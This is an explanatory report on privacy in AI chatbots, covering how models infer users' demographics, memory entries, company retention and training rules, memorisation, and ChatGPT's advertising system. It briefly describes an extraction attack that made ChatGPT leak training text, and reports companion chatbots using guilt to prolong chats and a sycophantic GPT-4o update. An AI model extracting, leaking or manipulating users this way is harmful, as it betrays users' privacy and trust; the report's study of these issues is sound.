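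Zaman and Garimella tested this on the ChatGPT histories of the same 1,057 people. They first removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 to infer the users' age, gender and country from the rest. The published figures imply that it got the country right for about 81% of users, compared with 43% for always guessing India. It got gender right for about 76%, compared with 66% for always guessing "male", and age group for 52%, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common group. The gain was much larger for country than for the other two, partly because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese.

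For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also tested income, education and religion. They used the F1 score, which combines how often a guess is correct with what share of true cases the model finds, up to a maximum of 1. Guesses from ChatGPT histories scored 0.56 for monthly income, 0.78 for education and 0.71 for religion. Google searches revealed income slightly better (0.62), and YouTube searches revealed religion better (0.83). The study did not test health, so how reliably a model can infer an unstated illness from a long chat history remains open.

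The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to infer that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It identified only half of the women as women, misplaced about half of the Pakistanis, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. If the woman in the example mentions "my wife" but gives no clear sign of her sex, a system may infer that she is a heterosexual man, which would hide her orientation but give her a false profile.

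### The example message as a memory entry

If a memory feature saved everything in the message from the woman with bipolar disorder, it might produce the following hypothetical entries.

| What she typed | Possible entry | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "I have bipolar disorder" | User has bipolar disorder. | Almost nothing |
| "I've stopped taking my medication" | User does not take medication for bipolar disorder. | A recent change now looks like a settled habit |
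| "I'm two months behind on rent" | User has financial difficulties. | One debt has become a general trait, with no date |
| "I haven't told my wife" | User is married. | The secret has disappeared |

The last entry also leaves out the question of what she was hiding. A fuller version, such as "User conceals her finances from her wife", would replace that question with a guess and add a judgment of her character that she never offered.

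Losing the fact that the information was secret may do the most immediate harm. In terms of contextual integrity, her last clause described a limit on where the information should go. Suppose that she and her wife later plan a holiday with the chatbot, and it suggests somewhere cheap, citing her financial difficulties. The suggestion would be considerate, but it would reveal those difficulties to her wife.

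Her wife is in the profile too. Garimella found identifying information about other people in 5.8% of memories, and more than a quarter of the users had at least one such memory. Real entries about money can be much more specific than the one in the table. One memory, in Portuguese, recorded overdue mortgage payments, their due dates and the threat of foreclosure.

Claude's default settings should keep the diagnosis and the medication out of memory. They might allow the rent, because debt isn't on Anthropic's list of sensitive subjects, though Claude never saves financial account numbers. They might also allow the marriage, because Claude remembers the people in a user's life, even though a note about her wife would suggest her sexual orientation.

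ChatGPT's background process could improve the entries by adding dates, for example "In May 2026, the user said she was two months behind on rent." Keeping them current is harder, because catching up on rent or restarting medication has no scheduled date, unlike the end of a trip to Singapore. Unless she mentions the change in a later chat, her profile will probably continue to describe her as behind on rent and off her medication.

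## How long conversations are kept, who reads them and which train models

Even if the woman with bipolar disorder turned off ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI could still train a model on her message, because memory and model training have separate settings. Turning both off still leaves the conversation in her history. Company rules determine how long it stays there, who may read it and what else happens to it. Companies spread these rules over many documents and often revise them.

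In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University worked out companies' rules for users' chats as of May 2025. They classified by hand 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including six from OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced shortly before the paper came out.

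The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training. The conclusion about Amazon is based on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company might review and keep conversations to improve its AI models. The study does not cover xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or companion services such as Replika, which probably receive some of the most intimate conversations.

### The rules in late 2026

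Companies still normally train models on users' conversations by default. OpenAI does so for Free, Plus and Pro accounts until the user turns training off, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The tables below also draw on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Meta's *Privacy Policy*.

The entries for Microsoft and Meta are older. Those for Microsoft come from King and colleagues, who also found no clear way in Meta's policies to opt out of training. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta let only people in Europe and Brazil opt out.

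| Company and date of rules | Consumer chats train models by default | How to refuse | Human review | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October–November 2026 | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use temporary chats | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and (unless the user opts out) training | No training by default |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, by the Stanford team's 2025 classification | Turn off the model improvement setting, or use incognito chats | No mention of review for training in the 2025 policies | Generally no training by default (2025) |
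| Google, October 2026 | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity", or use temporary chats | Staff and contractors read some chats; review for safety continues after opting out | Separate terms; an administrator controls the settings |
| Meta, December 2025 | Yes | No general opt-out outside Europe and Brazil (2024) | Yes, in some cases | Customers' chats with a business that uses Meta's AI may improve that AI (July 2025) |
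| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes | Opt-out setting | Not specified | Generally no training by default |

| Company and date of rules | Normal retention | After the user deletes a chat | Safety exceptions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats | Removal within 30 days, except for copies already de-identified | Longer for security or legal reasons | The whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out |
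| Anthropic, July 2026 | As long as "reasonably necessary"; up to 5 years for de-identified training copies | Removal within 30 days; no use in future training | 2 years for flagged chats, 7 years for their safety scores | 5 years |
| Google, October 2026 | 18 months, adjustable; 72 hours for temporary chats or with "Keep activity" off | Chats that a person has reviewed remain for up to 3 years | Longer for security and abuse prevention | Up to 3 years |
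| Meta, December 2025 | No fixed period | No use in future training (2024) | Longer to prevent harm or investigate violations | Not specified (2025) |

Businesses get more privacy by default than individuals, even individuals who pay. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, for example, start with training switched on, so King and colleagues' description of a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default is not quite accurate. Anthropic also promises, in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, to delete within 30 days most text that other companies' software sends to its models, whether or not anyone asks.

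Conversations on a work account are not used by default to train models, but under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, an organisation's administrators may be able to read them. An employee who confides in the office chatbot may therefore expose her secret to her employer, who could do her more immediate harm than training would.

Deletion works least well for chats that someone has reviewed. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it, which helps to hide the user's identity. But because of this disconnection, deleting the chat no longer deletes the reviewed copy, as Google explained in May 2026. If the woman typed her message in December 2026, Google would delete the copy in her account by default in mid-2028, but could keep a reviewed copy until about the end of 2029.

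OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat. To keep that promise, it presumably must be able to trace the training copy back to the original chat, which makes the copy easier to withdraw but less anonymous.

Giving feedback can override a user's privacy settings. If a user who has opted out of training clicks the thumbs-up under a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files. Users may well click the thumbs-up when a reply has comforted them, and the conversation leading up to that reply is likely to be personal.

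Mistaken safety flags can also prolong storage. Anthropic's two-year retention period applies to chats that an automated system flags as breaking the company's rules, so an earnest conversation about drugs or abuse that is wrongly flagged could be kept as long as a real violation. Courts can also suspend deletion, as OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* describes.

### How the rules have moved

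Anthropic made the largest change. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), published in August, gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. King and colleagues classify the new system as opt-out, meaning that Anthropic trains on a user's chats unless the user refuses.

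Anthropic also extended retention to five years for people who allow training. The new terms cover new chats and any old ones the user resumes. King and colleagues report a 30-day retention period for people who refuse, but according to Anthropic's own page, the 30 days start when the user deletes the chat. Anthropic could therefore keep chats for much longer than 30 days if someone refuses training but never deletes them.

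Google's main retention periods have hardly changed since the Stanford study, though users can now choose to keep their activity indefinitely instead of for 3, 18 or 36 months. Even if users opt out, Google can still process their chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Meta's December 2025 policy brought its AI features under the same terms as the rest of Facebook. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) points out that the information Meta collects includes what other people tell its AI about a user. If a woman asked Meta AI how to help her wife, who has bipolar disorder, Meta could receive the diagnosis even if her wife had never used the chatbot.

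Five months later Meta introduced a much more private option. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) quotes the company's promise that it does not save these conversations and cannot see them. Meta should be unable to train on text it can't read, although TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* notes that the announcement stated no separate training policy. A security firm also questioned whether the system for outside verification was fully working in May, but its finding did not show that Meta could read the chats.

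### From a chat to a training example

A company first excludes the chats it may not use, which are temporary chats and those from most business accounts and from people who have opted out, apart from the feedback exceptions. It then selects from the rest. Companies disclose little about how they select, but Google sends only a subset of chats to reviewers, who look for poor, inaccurate or harmful replies.

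Companies can remove identifiers from conversations before training on them. Software can find an email address or phone number by its pattern, and a language model can recognise most names from context. Microsoft's commitment, made in 2025, is the most specific. It promised to remove names, contact details, device identifiers and sensitive personal data before training, and to blur faces in images. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in training data. King and colleagues found no such commitment from Amazon, Google or Meta, though those companies may still remove identifiers.

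Reviewers may then turn a chat into training data. At Google, they assess the chatbot's reply and suggest a better one. If Gemini had given the woman a list of debt charities and ignored the medication, a reviewer might write a reply urging her to call her doctor. The training example would be her message and the improved reply.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides training into pre-training, which comes first and uses a huge collection of text, and post-training, which includes the methods that can make a chatbot warm. A corrected reply is most useful in post-training because it gives the model an example of a good answer.

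Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired text more likely, and nobody can then remove a single conversation from the model. Anthropic tells users that turning training off or deleting a chat does not affect models it has already trained or training runs in progress.

### The people who read chats

Companies warn users about human readers, usually in help pages. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used", and Google has a similar warning. OpenAI says it limits access to authorised people who need it, logs each access and binds its contractors to confidentiality. These measures should deter staff from browsing conversations idly, but a stranger can still read them for the purposes OpenAI allows.

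King and colleagues describe a 2025 Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The headline referred to "intimate talks" with Meta's chatbot. The reporters identified at least one person from the chat data they received. Accounts from a few contractors can't establish how often this happens, but the reporters' identification of a person is harder to dismiss because it did not depend on anyone's memory.

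Inshorts' *What does Meta's privacy policy say as workers claim they saw recordings* summarises reports in two Swedish newspapers that contractors had reviewed recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in which users undressed or had sex. The reports concern recordings rather than chats, but Meta's rules allow people to review both.

Meta has given a safety reason for human review, explaining in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that people and automated systems review interactions partly to improve what its models produce. A human reviewer can notice that a sympathetic reply encouraged someone to stop taking medication, which an automated check might miss. But users would often be especially reluctant to let a contractor read the conversations where human review would help most.

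### A story without a name

Suppose a company removes the woman's name, address and phone number from her conversation. It still describes a woman who has bipolar disorder, is married to a woman and is two months behind on rent. Imagine that she also mentions her town, which has 100,000 adults, and that one in 40 of them has bipolar disorder, one in 200 is a woman married to a woman, and one in 25 is that far behind on rent. If the three facts were independent, the expected number of people who fit would be

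100,000 × 1/40 × 1/200 × 1/25 = 0.5

These rates are invented, and real facts are rarely independent. Illness can cause debt, for example. Still, a few ordinary details can be enough that a story fits almost no one else.

A stranger might have trouble identifying her from these details, because no public list records who has stopped taking medication. Her landlord could recognise her much more easily, since he already knows about the rent and perhaps her marriage, and he would then learn about the illness. Her wife might recognise her from a turn of phrase alone. Whether a conversation is anonymous therefore depends on what its reader already knows, and a company can't check that for every contractor.

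Removing more detail would better protect users' privacy, but it would also make the conversation much less useful for training. For example, a chatbot cannot learn to give good advice about debt and bipolar disorder from a message with both details removed. King and colleagues also note that a conversation can reveal the context of a sensitive fact, such as how someone contracted HIV.

### Whether a model can repeat one user's chat

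Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training text. Researchers often test for it by giving the model the words that preceded a passage and checking whether it reproduces the passage word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some passages had appeared in only one document.

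ChatGPT's later training made it less likely to recite text, but did not erase what the underlying model had memorised. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced training text, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 passages. They confirmed the passages by finding the same text on the public web, so they could not have identified a private chat in the output.

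Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models produced passages occurring ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages occurring once. Carlini's group found that larger models memorise more, and that longer prompts draw out more of the memorised text. Most personal conversations occur only once, so a model is less likely to reproduce them, but a user who pastes the same account of her illness into every new chat loses some of that protection.

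The large amount of training data also helps her. Meta says that models generally train on trillions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. A chat of 1,000 tokens would make up one ten-billionth of a collection of 10 trillion. Post-training uses much smaller collections, and developers may go through them several times, so a chat used there could have a stronger effect on the model.

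None of these experiments measured how likely a current model is to repeat a consumer's chat. The chance is probably very small for any particular conversation, especially if the company has removed duplicates and identifiers. But if one chat in a million were recoverable and a company trained on 500 million chats, 500 would be recoverable.

Meta says it also trains its models to withhold private information, and Anthropic told users in 2025 that it trains Claude not to repeat personal data even when someone asks for it. King and colleagues object that attackers have repeatedly got around such safeguards. For the woman in the example, a contractor reading her message is a more direct risk than a model repeating it, because the contractor sees the whole story without having to get around any safeguards.

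### Separate health and finance features

OpenAI has made stronger promises for some sensitive conversations. When it introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there, and that information from Health would not flow into ordinary chats. These promises covered only what users typed in Health, so if a user mentioned her medication in an ordinary chat while asking for help with a letter to her landlord, the ordinary rules would apply.

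The similarly named ChatGPT for Healthcare is a product for organisations, and OpenAI does not train models on its conversations by default. A patient who reads about its protections could easily assume they cover her own account.

OpenAI's general policy treats data from connected services as "Content", which the company may use for training. Unless OpenAI makes a stricter promise for its finance feature, whether it can train on a user's connected bank data would therefore depend on her training setting. Google's Gemini notice also covers information from connected apps, which Google may use to improve Gemini. Google's payments app, Wallet, may keep its own record after the user deletes the chat.

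Even a firm promise not to train models on users' information covers only one use of it. The company still has to store the information for as long as the feature needs it, and may have to let staff investigate abuse or answer a legal demand. Someone who connects her medical records may hear "private" and expect none of this to happen.

### The companies' reasons and the objections

OpenAI argues that training on conversations makes its models more accurate, capable and safe, and better at solving users' problems. Microsoft has argued that a wide range of conversations helps its models serve people from different regions and cultures. Both arguments have some merit. Real users ask confused and desperate questions that paid test-writers might not think of, and a chatbot trained without them could handle similar questions worse.

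King and colleagues object mainly to companies training on chats by default. Few people change settings whose effects they can't see, so most training chats come from people who never decided whether to allow it. In the British survey by Grosse and Ebert, more than half of users did not know their chats could be used for training. King and colleagues also criticise the label "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusal look selfish. They would require companies to ask before training on chats and to filter out personal information by default.

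Asking users first would have a drawback, since those who agreed might differ from those who didn't, and the models could serve the second group less well. The case for filtering out sensitive messages is stronger. Claude already leaves health, religion and politics out of its memory unless the user allows them, which suggests Anthropic could recognise many such messages and leave them out of training too.

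Safety justifies keeping some chats for a while, but it doesn't fully explain how long the companies keep them. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, partly to protect users and the public. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety, ten times as long. Investigating abuse might take weeks, and OpenAI may have good reasons for the longer period, but Google evidently runs a very large chatbot with the shorter one. King and colleagues point out that long-term storage also creates a risk, because years of conversations form a detailed record of someone's life and a valuable target for hackers.

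## Advertising and the value of what users reveal

ChatGPT users who turn off training and memory can still see ads based on what they type. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with American adults on its Free plan and its Go plan, which then cost $8 a month. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system, and it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

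Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links his later change of mind to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

### How an ad reaches a conversation

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026. Suppose a user asks for cheap dinner ideas and mentions two messages later that he has one pan and no oven. By the account in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system would then:

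- turn the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and look for ads that might match;
- have a language model interpret the conversation and nominate candidates;
- check how relevant and engaging each candidate is, and remove any that break OpenAI's rules, exceed the advertiser's budget or duplicate another ad;
- run an auction to decide which ad appears and what the advertiser pays;
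- make a last check, which can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system interprets intent over several turns. If a user asks for dinners and mentions having no oven, the missing oven could therefore affect the choice of ad as much as the request itself.

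Advertisers influence the match by supplying "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. They also bid. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a help page for advertisers, suggests starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click and describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. OpenAI doesn't give the formula there. In the usual version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click, and the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score:

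price per click = (b₂ × q₂) / q₁

Here b₂ is the runner-up's bid, q₂ is the chance of a click on the runner-up's ad, and q₁ is the chance of a click on the winner's. Suppose a lender bids $5 and has a 1% chance of a click, while a budgeting app bids $3 and has a 2% chance. The app wins because its bid times its chance of a click is 6 cents, compared with the lender's 5 cents, and it pays $2.50 per click.

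OpenAI runs the ad system separately from the model that writes the replies, and ChatGPT can't access an ad unless the user shares it. This should keep advertisers from influencing the answers, but the ad system still has to process the conversation to find a matching ad.

### What the advertiser learns

OpenAI does not give advertisers users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. It reports totals, such as how many people saw an ad, clicked it and went on to buy something.

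A click can still suggest to an advertiser what a user was discussing. Advertisers write separate context hints for each group of ads, and they can add a tracking code to the link. If a debt-relief company runs one group of ads for conversations about rent arrears, it can guess that a visitor who arrives with that group's code was probably discussing them. If she then enters her name in a form, the company can connect her name to that guess without seeing her chat. The guess may be wrong, because context hints don't guarantee where an ad appears. A click would reveal more if the company had aimed the ad at a list of known email addresses or phone numbers, as advertisers on Facebook and Google can.

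Advertisers can also send information to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Ads*, a page for developers, offers them code for their websites that reports visitors' actions, such as purchases, to OpenAI. The company can therefore learn what some users did after they left the chat.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which give advertisers a more direct route to what users reveal. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with the business's own chatbot, and the business sees the messages the user sends. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, chatbots that asked for personal information got it from far more people than a web form did, so a business might learn much more from a sponsored conversation than from an ordinary landing page. A user who has just been confiding in ChatGPT may also not notice that they are now talking to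 an advertiser's chatbot.

### Past chats, memory and the three ad settings

Accounts of what information OpenAI uses to choose ads in ChatGPT appear to conflict. OpenAI's February 2026 announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, listed the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. In August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that ads depended on the user's current question, rough location and device, but not on what ChatGPT remembered from earlier chats, "at least not yet".

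The October version of OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that past chats and memory can help select ads only if the user has personalisation on. Personalised ads were not available at first in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). OpenAI's rules, including those for Europe, provide for three modes.

| Mode | What selects the ads | Who can use it |
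|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The current chat, general location and language, past interactions with ads, and past chats and memory if the user allows them | Free and Go users where OpenAI offers it |
| Generic | The current chat, general location and language | Free and Go users |
| Ad-free with limits | No ads, but fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation | Free users only |

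Privacy lawyers call the generic mode contextual advertising. Users who want personalised ads that don't draw on their older conversations can switch off "Past chats and memory" separately. They can also clear their ads data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. Whether a choice between ads and a more limited service is valid consent is a question for European data protection law.

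OpenAI shows no ads in temporary chats or on Plus, Pro, business and education accounts. It also shows none to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18, and it estimates age partly from the topics a person discusses.

These rules direct the ads at people who can't or won't pay for a more expensive plan. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines this group in a large-scale analysis. Someone behind on her rent has more reason than most to be on the free plan, and she is also an attractive customer for lenders.

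### The changing rules on health and money

In February, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". By August it had begun to accept some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

Under the October version, health and financial companies can advertise if they meet strict criteria. OpenAI still bars all ads near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics", and accepts no political advertising. The earlier version said "health" rather than "personal health", so a question about how much protein lentils contain would seem to fall outside the new ban, though it arguably fell within the old one. OpenAI also removed "regulated", which would ordinarily cover credit and insurance, from its description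 of topics to avoid.

Debt is not among the named examples, but it could still count as sensitive in some conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards also aim to keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. Ads would probably be allowed beside a calm question about comparing loans, but probably shouldn't appear beside a despairing message about eviction. The system has to tell such cases apart from the user's wording, which is already an issue for current advertisers. WeightWatchers is one of the companies whose results OpenAI publicised. Its ads might suit someone planning low-calorie dinners but could harm someone with an eating disorder who asks for the same recipes without mentioning the illness.

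Even a very accurate filter would make many mistakes at ChatGPT's scale. At the start of 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking it about health. If each had one conversation where OpenAI's rules forbid ads, and the filter missed one in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate), ads could appear in 40,000 of those conversations a day. Excluding users on ad-free plans would lower that number.

A larger gap in the rules is that they determine where an ad can appear, not what information can be used to select it. A user's conversation about illness may carry no ads, but ChatGPT might save something from it to memory and use memory to choose an ad for a later conversation about holidays. On its help page, OpenAI refers to "select signals" from a user's wider ChatGPT activity without specifying whether these exclude health or debt. It does promise that advertisers will not receive such information.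 Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, was sceptical of such promises. In his paraphrase, OpenAI won't sell users' data but will "lease it in aggregate and target you personally".

### Meta and the other companies

Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from ads, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI, typed or spoken, to personalise posts and ads on its services. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Because the ad appears elsewhere, perhaps days later, the user may never connect it with the conversation.

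Meta said it would not use conversations about religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. This list closely resembles the special categories of personal data in European law, and neither includes debt, divorce or unemployment. Meta initially did not use chats for ads in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. People elsewhere could adjust their ad preferences, but they could prevent this use of their chats entirely only by not talking to Meta AI.

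The other large companies have taken various positions:

- Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, as Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reported. It does show ads alongside AI-written answers in its search engine.
- Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023, when the chatbot was still named Bing Chat.
- Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI would let them pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. OpenAI promises to keep ads and answers apart, and this plan would bring them together.
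- Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads. It argued that even clearly separate ads would give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend with a chatbot. Anthropic also sells subscriptions in competition with OpenAI, so the promise was good marketing too.

### Which ads the example message could trigger

If the woman with bipolar disorder sent her message to ChatGPT on the free plan, the reply should carry no ads, because the message concerns her mental health. Her mention of rent should not prompt an ad either, but only because she mentioned it in the same message.

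Suppose she instead opened a new chat and asked for help with a letter to her landlord about two months' rent. A budgeting app or an approved lender could then bid to appear below the reply, unless the system classified the conversation as too sensitive. If she had personalisation and memory on, a saved note about "financial difficulties" might also influence which ad she saw when she later asked for recipes. In Europe, while personalised ads remain unavailable, only the recipe conversation could influence that ad.

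If she told Meta AI the same things in the United States, Meta's stated exclusions would keep her diagnosis and any inference about her sexual orientation out of ad selection. Her rent arrears could still affect the ads she sees on Facebook and Instagram. Claude would show her no ads, and the Gemini app wouldn't either under Google's position in January.

### From warmth to revenue

Critics of ads in chatbots often argue that warmth makes people use a chatbot for longer, that longer use leads them to disclose more, and that what they disclose improves ad targeting, which brings in more revenue. If all of this is true, a company that sells ads would profit from making its chatbot warmer, even if nobody there set out to exploit anyone.

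The evidence for the first step is mixed. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated warm versions of a chatbot as more engaging than cold ones, but most of the difference disappeared by the twentieth session. Ratings also aren't the same as time spent. A 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, which measured behaviour more directly, found that popular companion chatbots often responded to a goodbye with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, these replies made people send up to 14 times as many further messages. But the replies worked mainly by provoking curiosity and anger, so the study is better evidence that manipulation prolongs conversations than that kindness does.

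The second step holds partly because people who send more messages have more chances to disclose something. It is less certain that each message also becomes more revealing. Disclosure rose over five days in the Google DeepMind trial, but donated ChatGPT histories suggest it levels off.

No published experiment on ChatGPT tests the third step by comparing ads chosen with and without personal disclosures. OpenAI reported in March that ads were becoming more relevant as it learned from feedback, but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after the click. According to a measurement firm, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through its search ads. That advantage could come entirely from what people were asking at that moment.

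Researchers have measured the fourth step on ordinary websites, with very different results. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for 52% less than ads shown to comparable users. In 2019, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a publisher earned only about 4% more from visitors whom advertisers could track with a cookie. Either figure could be a poor guide to chatbots, where users already describe what they want in detail during the current conversation.

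The auction formula suggests another limit. The company's expected revenue each time it shows an ad is the winner's price multiplied by the chance of a click:

q₁ × (b₂ × q₂) / q₁ = b₂ × q₂

The company's expected revenue from showing the ad equals the runner-up's score, which is 5 cents in the example of the lender and the budgeting app. If the company learns something that doubles the chance of a click on the app's ad, the app gets twice as many clicks at half the price, and the company earns nothing extra. The company gains only if the information also makes a competing advertiser's ad more attractive. The economists Jonathan Levin and Paul Milgrom warned in 2010 that very precise targeting can leave too few bidders for each user.

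OpenAI may already have too few bidders for its ad space. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that the company has turned to two advertising technology firms to find more. Personal information is therefore worth most to OpenAI when many advertisers want to reach the same sort of person. Someone who needs money quickly is probably a good example.

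OpenAI's ad revenue growth doesn't measure the value of targeting either. The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $100 million in late March, when fewer than a fifth of eligible users had seen ads. The tenfold rise by August came with more users and countries and many more advertisers. Prices had meanwhile fallen, with some buyers receiving offers as low as $15 per thousand views in March, a quarter of the launch price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

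### A worked example

The table uses invented figures to follow one average user for a month. A neutral chatbot shows an ad with one reply in ten. A warm one gets 10% more messages. The extra messages are either about ordinary subjects, which slightly improve ad targeting, or about private troubles, in which case the company shows no ads with them and reuses nothing from them.

| Invented figures, per user per month | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot, more ordinary talk | Warm chatbot, more talk about private troubles |
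|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Ads shown | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Chance of a click on each ad | 1.00% | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| Price per click | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Ad revenue | 30.0 cents | 34.7 cents | 30.0 cents |
| Cost of answering, at 0.2 cents a message | 20.0 cents | 22.0 cents | 22.0 cents |
| Left over | 10.0 cents | 12.7 cents | 8.0 cents |

In the middle column, about two-thirds of the extra revenue comes from showing one more ad and a third from better targeting. A company could therefore profit from keeping people talking even if it never used anything they disclosed.

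In the last column, the company loses money on the conversations that warmth seems most likely to encourage, assuming it reuses nothing from them. If the company saved what users said about their troubles and used that to choose ads in later chats, those conversations could become profitable. A rule against reuse would weaken the incentive to encourage them more than a rule about where ads can appear.

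### Reasons the incentive may be weaker

Subscriptions currently earn far more per customer than ads do. At the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in less than $1 a year for each of its roughly one billion weekly users, though many of them saw no ads. A Go subscriber at the original American price paid $96 a year. Once someone has subscribed, each extra message costs the company money. A subscription business still has a reason to make its chatbot warm, because people who feel attached to it are more likely to renew, but it doesn't need to know sensitive details about them, such as their debts.

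According to Battelle's *Again, What About the AI Ads?* (2026), OpenAI has promised $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. At that size, the target would require about $83 per user per year, close to the annual price of a Go subscription.

Ads could also drive users away, especially those who confide in a chatbot. If people suspected that a sympathetic reply was leading up to a sale, they might say less, and the second step of the argument would fail. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This was based on the company's own data after less than two months, when most eligible users had yet to see an ad. OpenAI also states in its advertising principles that it does not optimise for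 time spent. If it keeps to this, the first step is much weaker, though outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

Contextual ads weaken the case for collecting personal information. Someone who asks which mattress to buy has already revealed nearly everything needed to choose an ad, and a record of her divorce would add little. OpenAI could test this by comparing its revenue per ad in Europe, where it does not personalise ads, with its revenue per ad where it does. If the gap were small after adjusting for differences in prices and spending between countries, that would suggest OpenAI could do without the profiles.

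### Whether any company has tuned warmth to obtain data

No public evidence shows that a company made its chatbot warmer to get more personal information from users. The existing evidence concerns users' approval and repeat visits. After withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable replies. The New York Times later reported that the company had gone ahead with the update after tests showed that its users were more likely to return. Also in 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to send users follow-up messages about earlier conversations to keep them coming back.

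These cases support the first step of the incentive argument better than the later steps. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update about nine months before ChatGPT carried ads, so ad revenue can't have been an immediate reward for it. Claude also replies sympathetically, though it has no ads. Preference training can produce warmth without any plan to collect data.

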